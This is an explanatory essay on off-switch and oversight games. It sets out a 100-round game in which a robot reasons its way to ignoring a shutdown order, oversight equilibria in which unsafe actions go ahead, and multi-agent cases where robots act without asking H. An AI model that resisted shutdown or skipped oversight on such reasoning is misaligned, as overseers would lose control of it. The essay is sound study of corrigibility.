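Asking for approval can do more harm than it prevents. Suppose a household robot asks H before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or moves a cushion. It performs 500 such actions a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one H would have stopped, with a loss to her of 2 if it goes ahead. Asking every time prevents an average loss of 500 × 0.001 × 2 = 1 per day. If each question causes her a loss of 0.05, the questions cause a total loss of 25 per day. She would probably stop reading them or stop using the robot.

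In the original game, rinsing a plate without asking and disabling the off switch are the same move, a. When asking takes H's time, it makes sense to separate the two. A working switch takes none of H's time, so R has no reason to disable it just to avoid the delay of asking. R can rinse the plate without permission and still stop if H is watching and presses the switch. If H is rational, R also loses nothing by leaving the switch alone. R therefore has reason to keep the switch working however long asking takes, but if asking takes enough time, R no longer has reason to wait for permission. If R doesn't wait, H is protected only against harm that she notices in time.

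Whether R can safely skip trivial questions depends on how it decides which ones are trivial. R should compare the utility lost by asking with L, the expected harm that H would prevent, not just with the probability of harm. Suppose R could mix two cleaning products. This would save H some scrubbing, worth 2, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of filling the kitchen with toxic gas, a loss of 10,000. L is 1, twenty times the utility lost by asking, so R asks.

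A robot with accurate beliefs would therefore ask H about the cleaning products but not the mugs, which seems more useful than asking about everything and not much more dangerous. But if R has never considered that the products might react, its L is zero and it mixes them without asking. R also has to estimate how much H minds being interrupted. If its designer sets c too high, perhaps because customers complain about questions, R will skip some questions that H would have wanted to answer.

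### A hundred rounds

Now suppose approval is free again and the game lasts 100 rounds. R has two possible actions, a and b. Each time R carries out an action, it is worth −1 to H if the action is a and 1 if it is b, but only H knows this. In each round R can carry out an action, propose one, do nothing until the next round, or switch itself off for good. H can answer a proposal by allowing it or by telling R to switch off. R switches off only if it carries out this order itself, so it can ignore the order.

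R proposes action a in the first round, and H tells it to switch off. R correctly concludes that a is not worth doing. In a one-round game it would obey, because it has nothing else to offer her. But 99 rounds remain, and R has not yet asked about action b. Suppose R thinks b is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. If R stays on and proposes b, H will approve it if it is good and refuse it if it is bad, so staying on has an expected value of 0.5 × 99 = 49.5. Switching off is worth 0, so R stays on. It would do so even if it thought b had only a 1 per cent chance of being good.

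R still works for H and still treats her answer as evidence, but she can refuse only by switching R off. In a single round, refusing a and switching R off have the same effect. Over 100 rounds, refusing a avoids a loss of 1, while switching R off also gives up the 99 that b could still earn. She would do better to allow a once, lose 1 and gain 99 from b afterwards, provided R then moved on to b. Her answers would therefore no longer be a reliable guide to U_a, even if R had to obey them.

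A third answer, "wait", solves this problem. It tells R to stay on but not carry out the action. H says "wait" if some other action is worth doing, and tells R to switch off only if none is. R can then infer from a shutdown order that nothing it could do in the remaining rounds would help her, so it has no reason to stay on and obeys.

But R obeys only if it trusts H not to confuse the two answers. Suppose R thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that b is good and H ordered the shutdown by mistake. If R can repeat the question until it is sure of her answer, staying on to check is worth almost 0.01 × 99, or about 1. Switching off is still worth 0, so R stays on. The more rounds remain, the less doubt it takes to make R disobey.

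This calculation and MIRI's argument about fully updated deference both assume that R does no harm by staying on. A real H might want R off for reasons unrelated to a or b, for example because somebody has broken into R's software. R would need to count that possibility against staying on.

R could also propose a plan for all 100 rounds. If H could judge the whole plan as well as she judges a single action, the game would reduce to one round, with the plan in place of a, and Theorem 1 would apply. But long plans are harder to judge. H could approve only plans in which R asks before every action, which is easy to check, but she would then have to answer 100 questions. If each question reduced the payoff by 0.3, together they would take away 30 of the 100 that b could yield. A designer who makes H's judgements easier may therefore increase the payoff lost to oversight.

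### Corrigibility as a matter of degree

When R ignores the order to switch off in the 100-round game, it pauses and proposes something else instead of carrying out a. The household robot that skips questions about mugs also stops if H tells it to. Neither robot is strictly corrigible, but both avoid doing what H has just refused, so it may be more useful to treat corrigibility as a matter of degree than as something a robot either has or lacks.

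To rely on this idea, a designer would need to know how much corrigibility is enough and how much harm a robot that falls short of the strict standard could do. The 100-round game doesn't establish either. R's disobedience is mild in this game because R has the right goal and learns correctly from H's answer. Carey's robot with the sign error ignores the order and keeps doing what H wants to stop.

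### Choosing when to ask and when to check

*The Oversight Game* models many rounds, with a penalty for both asking and checking. In each round, R decides whether to act or ask, and at the same time H decides whether to trust R or check its action. Her check has an effect only if R asks, in which case she can replace the action with another or switch R off.

In the version with the strongest guarantees, the designer lists the unsafe actions for each situation, and R and H receive the same reward. They lose a large amount (50 in one test) if an unsafe action goes ahead, and a small amount (0.1 in that test) each time R asks and each time H checks. The table shows the reward for a single step when R is about to do something unsafe, omitting a 0.05 penalty that applies to every step.

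| | H trusts | H checks |
|---|---|---|
| R acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| R asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best result by far is for R to ask and H to check. But if R expects H to trust it, asking only adds a loss of 0.1, and if H expects R to act, checking also only adds a loss of 0.1. The players could therefore remain stuck at −50, with R acting and H trusting it. Both pairs of moves are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

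*The Oversight Game* proves that, if any safe pair of policies exists, the one with the least costly oversight is stable in a limited sense. Neither player can gain by switching to another policy that keeps the pair safe. The proof does not show that the players will find this pair.

In the tests, R and H came close to this policy or found other safe ones. The researchers trained a program to find an efficient route across a grid, then placed lava at three points along the route. When R asked and H checked, the program made a random move that avoided the lava, so H did not need to know where the program was going. After R and H had trained separately on the shared reward, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and each intervened in about 28 per cent of steps.

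In a second test, language models played both R and H in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On average, R asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky points and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. The test shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but it doesn't show that a person would check as reliably as the model that played H.

The reward already penalises unsafe actions, so R can learn when to ask without being uncertain about H's preferences. As in the off-switch game, the decision depends on how the expected harm compares with the reward lost through oversight. If asking and checking together lower the reward by 0.2 and an unsafe action lowers it by 50, asking and checking are worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2 / 50, or 0.4 per cent.

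Under this reward, R has no reason to ask about a hazard that the designer forgot to list. The off-switch game offers some protection against such omissions because R is uncertain about H's preferences and can ask when it suspects that H cares about something nobody has told it.

Another theorem in *The Oversight Game* gives conditions under which R cannot gain by acting instead of asking in a given situation if doing so makes H worse off. When R and H share a reward, this follows immediately, because any gain for R is also a gain for H. A weaker result covers rewards that are only approximately shared. If each player's reward differs from a common part by at most κ per round, and rewards one round later count γ times as much, a change that benefits R can leave H worse off by up to 4κ / (1 − γ). With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, this limit is 40, nearly the loss from an unsafe action in the lava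 test. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the two rewards are almost identical.

### Two robots that would each defer alone

With two robots, each has to consider what the other might do before H can answer. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies whether robots that would defer when alone still defer when other robots are present.

The robots, R₁ and R₂, choose at the same time whether to act, ask or switch off. The payoff is U₁ if only R₁'s action goes ahead, U₂ if only R₂'s does, and f(U₁, U₂) if both do. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the robots can have different beliefs about it. H decides whether to allow any action a robot asks about. If both ask, she can allow both actions, either one or neither.

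A robot is individually corrigible if, when all the other robots are off, asking is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. A group is corrigible if all the robots asking is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every Nash equilibrium without random moves, asking is at least as good for each robot as its alternatives.

In an earlier draft, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of two rival nations whose AI systems detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each system can respond at once, consult its own government or switch off. Each cell lists R₁'s payoff first, then R₂'s.

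| | R₂ acts | R₂ asks | R₂ switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| R₁ asks | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| R₁ switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If R₂ is off, R₁ prefers to ask, because asking gives it 5 and acting gives it 4. It also prefers to ask if R₂ asks, because the two governments can then coordinate, which is worth 6. But if R₂ acts, R₁ gets 3 by acting and 2 by asking. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both systems to ask, and also for both to act. The second equilibrium is enough to make the group incorrigible by the definition above.

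Each system prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, unlike the suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If R₁ is sure that R₂ will not switch off, R₁ asks whenever it thinks the probability that R₂ will act is below two thirds. A government could therefore make its own system more willing to ask by convincing it that the other side's system will ask too.

Agrawal and colleagues say that this example is not a direct case of their formal model. The nations have conflicting interests and separate overseers, while the model has one H and a common payoff. The example shows how rivalry can undo deference, but not whether robots that serve the same person would have the same problem.

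### When deference survives in a group

If H is rational, robots that share her payoff never do worse by leaving the decision to her. She picks the best of the options they leave open, and a robot that asks leaves open everything it could have done alone. Asking is therefore at least as good for every possible U₁ and U₂, whatever the robots believe about them, although Agrawal and colleagues present this as an ideal case in which the robots are also certain of the payoffs. So one part of Theorem 1, that R never does better than to ask, holds for any number of robots.

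Problems can arise if H makes mistakes. For a noisily rational H and a normal belief, Agrawal and colleagues find that a single robot is willing to ask exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

In the earlier example with μ and β both at 1, this puts the limit for σ at exactly √2.

Groups of such robots still defer if their payoffs are added together, f(U₁, U₂) = U₁ + U₂. Suppose one robot tidies H's study and another books her hotel. The hotel is worth the same to her whatever happens to the box of papers, so the booking doesn't affect whether the tidying robot should ask. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, a group of any size is corrigible if and only if each robot is individually corrigible. The proof does not require normal beliefs.

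When the payoffs do not add up, R₁ has to consider what its action contributes once R₂ has acted. This contribution is

z = f(U₁, U₂) − U₂.

R₁ then faces the original off-switch game with z in place of U_a. Suppose the two actions together add a bonus of 0.15, so that f(U₁, U₂) = U₁ + U₂ + 0.15. R₁ has a normal belief about U₁ with a mean of 0.4, and σ and β are both 1. This mean is below the limit of 0.5, so R₁ would ask if it were alone. If R₂ acts, the mean of z is 0.55, which is above the limit, so R₁ acts without asking. If both robots have this belief about their own actions, both acting without asking is a Nash equilibrium, even though each would have asked if alone.

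### Two advertising campaigns

Agrawal and colleagues also give an example in which asking together is not stable. Two robots each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and H is the marketing manager. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the payoff is 0.4U₁ + 0.6U₂. Each robot is optimistic about its own campaign, with a mean of 0.48, and pessimistic about the other's, with a mean of −0.48. All the standard deviations and β are 1. The table gives the expected payoffs of R₁ and R₂.

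| | R₂ launches | R₂ asks | R₂ scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| R₁ asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| R₁ scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other robot scrapped its campaign, each robot would ask, because asking would earn it 0.49 rather than 0.48. But if both plan to ask, R₁ can do slightly better by launching. R₂ then prefers to launch as well, and neither can gain by switching back to asking. Both launching is the only Nash equilibrium without random moves. Their expected payoffs are then −0.10 and 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had asked.

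R₁ launches because asking would allow H to run only R₂'s campaign, which R₁ expects to lose money. A rational H would never choose that campaign if the alternatives were better, but this H sometimes makes mistakes. The shared budget also reduces R₁'s uncertainty about its own contribution. If R₂ launches, R₁ contributes 0.4U₁ − 0.4U₂, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit for asking is then only 0.16.

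The problem can occur even when the means are further from the individual limit of 0.5 than the 0.48 used here. By the same calculation, both robots launching is a Nash equilibrium whenever they are optimistic about their own campaigns and equally pessimistic about each other's, with means larger than 0.3 in size. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures with many other ways of combining payoffs, and call such failures the norm. They leave the plots for those cases to an extended version of the paper.

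The example does require the robots to know that they disagree and keep their opinions anyway. Two robots that work for the same firm could compare their evidence first, which might remove much of the disagreement. Comparing evidence would not always be enough, because the robots in the example with the bonus can have the same beliefs.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that the robots choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. They suggest that letting one robot move first could either help or make matters worse. In the example with the two campaigns, letting R₁ move first helps if R₂ can see what R₁ did, because R₁ then asks, knowing that R₂ will ask too. Letting R₂ move first changes nothing, because R₂ expects R₁ to launch even if R₂ asks, so both launch. In the example with the rival nations, both systems ask no matter which moves first.

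### A more hopeful result from 2025

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had already studied a different game with two robots and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Each robot chooses between two actions or asks H to choose for it. H picks the better action for that robot with probability p and the worse one otherwise. The robots are unsure which of two games they are playing. Dable-Heath and colleagues call the game corrigible only if it has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both robots ask H.

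They first consider two games in which each robot has the same best action whatever the other does. Their example is a pair of industrial robots that don't know which of two resources to process. If the robots are uncertain enough and H is reliable enough, both ask H. This resembles the result for additive payoffs, because neither robot's best choice depends on the other's.

Dable-Heath and colleagues then make the robots unsure whether they are playing such a game or one like rock-paper-scissors, where the best move always depends on what the other player does. For some beliefs and some values of p, both robots still ask. For others, one robot asks more often as H becomes less reliable, the opposite of what happens with a single robot. They found this by computing the equilibria of one pair of games, so we know the effect is possible but not how common it is.

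Their other main result concerns a robot that defends a computer network against an attacking machine. Only the defender can ask H for help, and H sees the attacker's move before she answers. As in Theorem 1, the defender has an incentive to ask if H is always right and it is unsure which of its moves is better. If she is right only half the time, it never gains by asking.

This result assumes that the attacker doesn't know H is advising the defender. An attacker that knew could set off hundreds of false alarms, and H would have to spend time on each one. Asking her would then no longer be free, and the defender might do better to decide alone.
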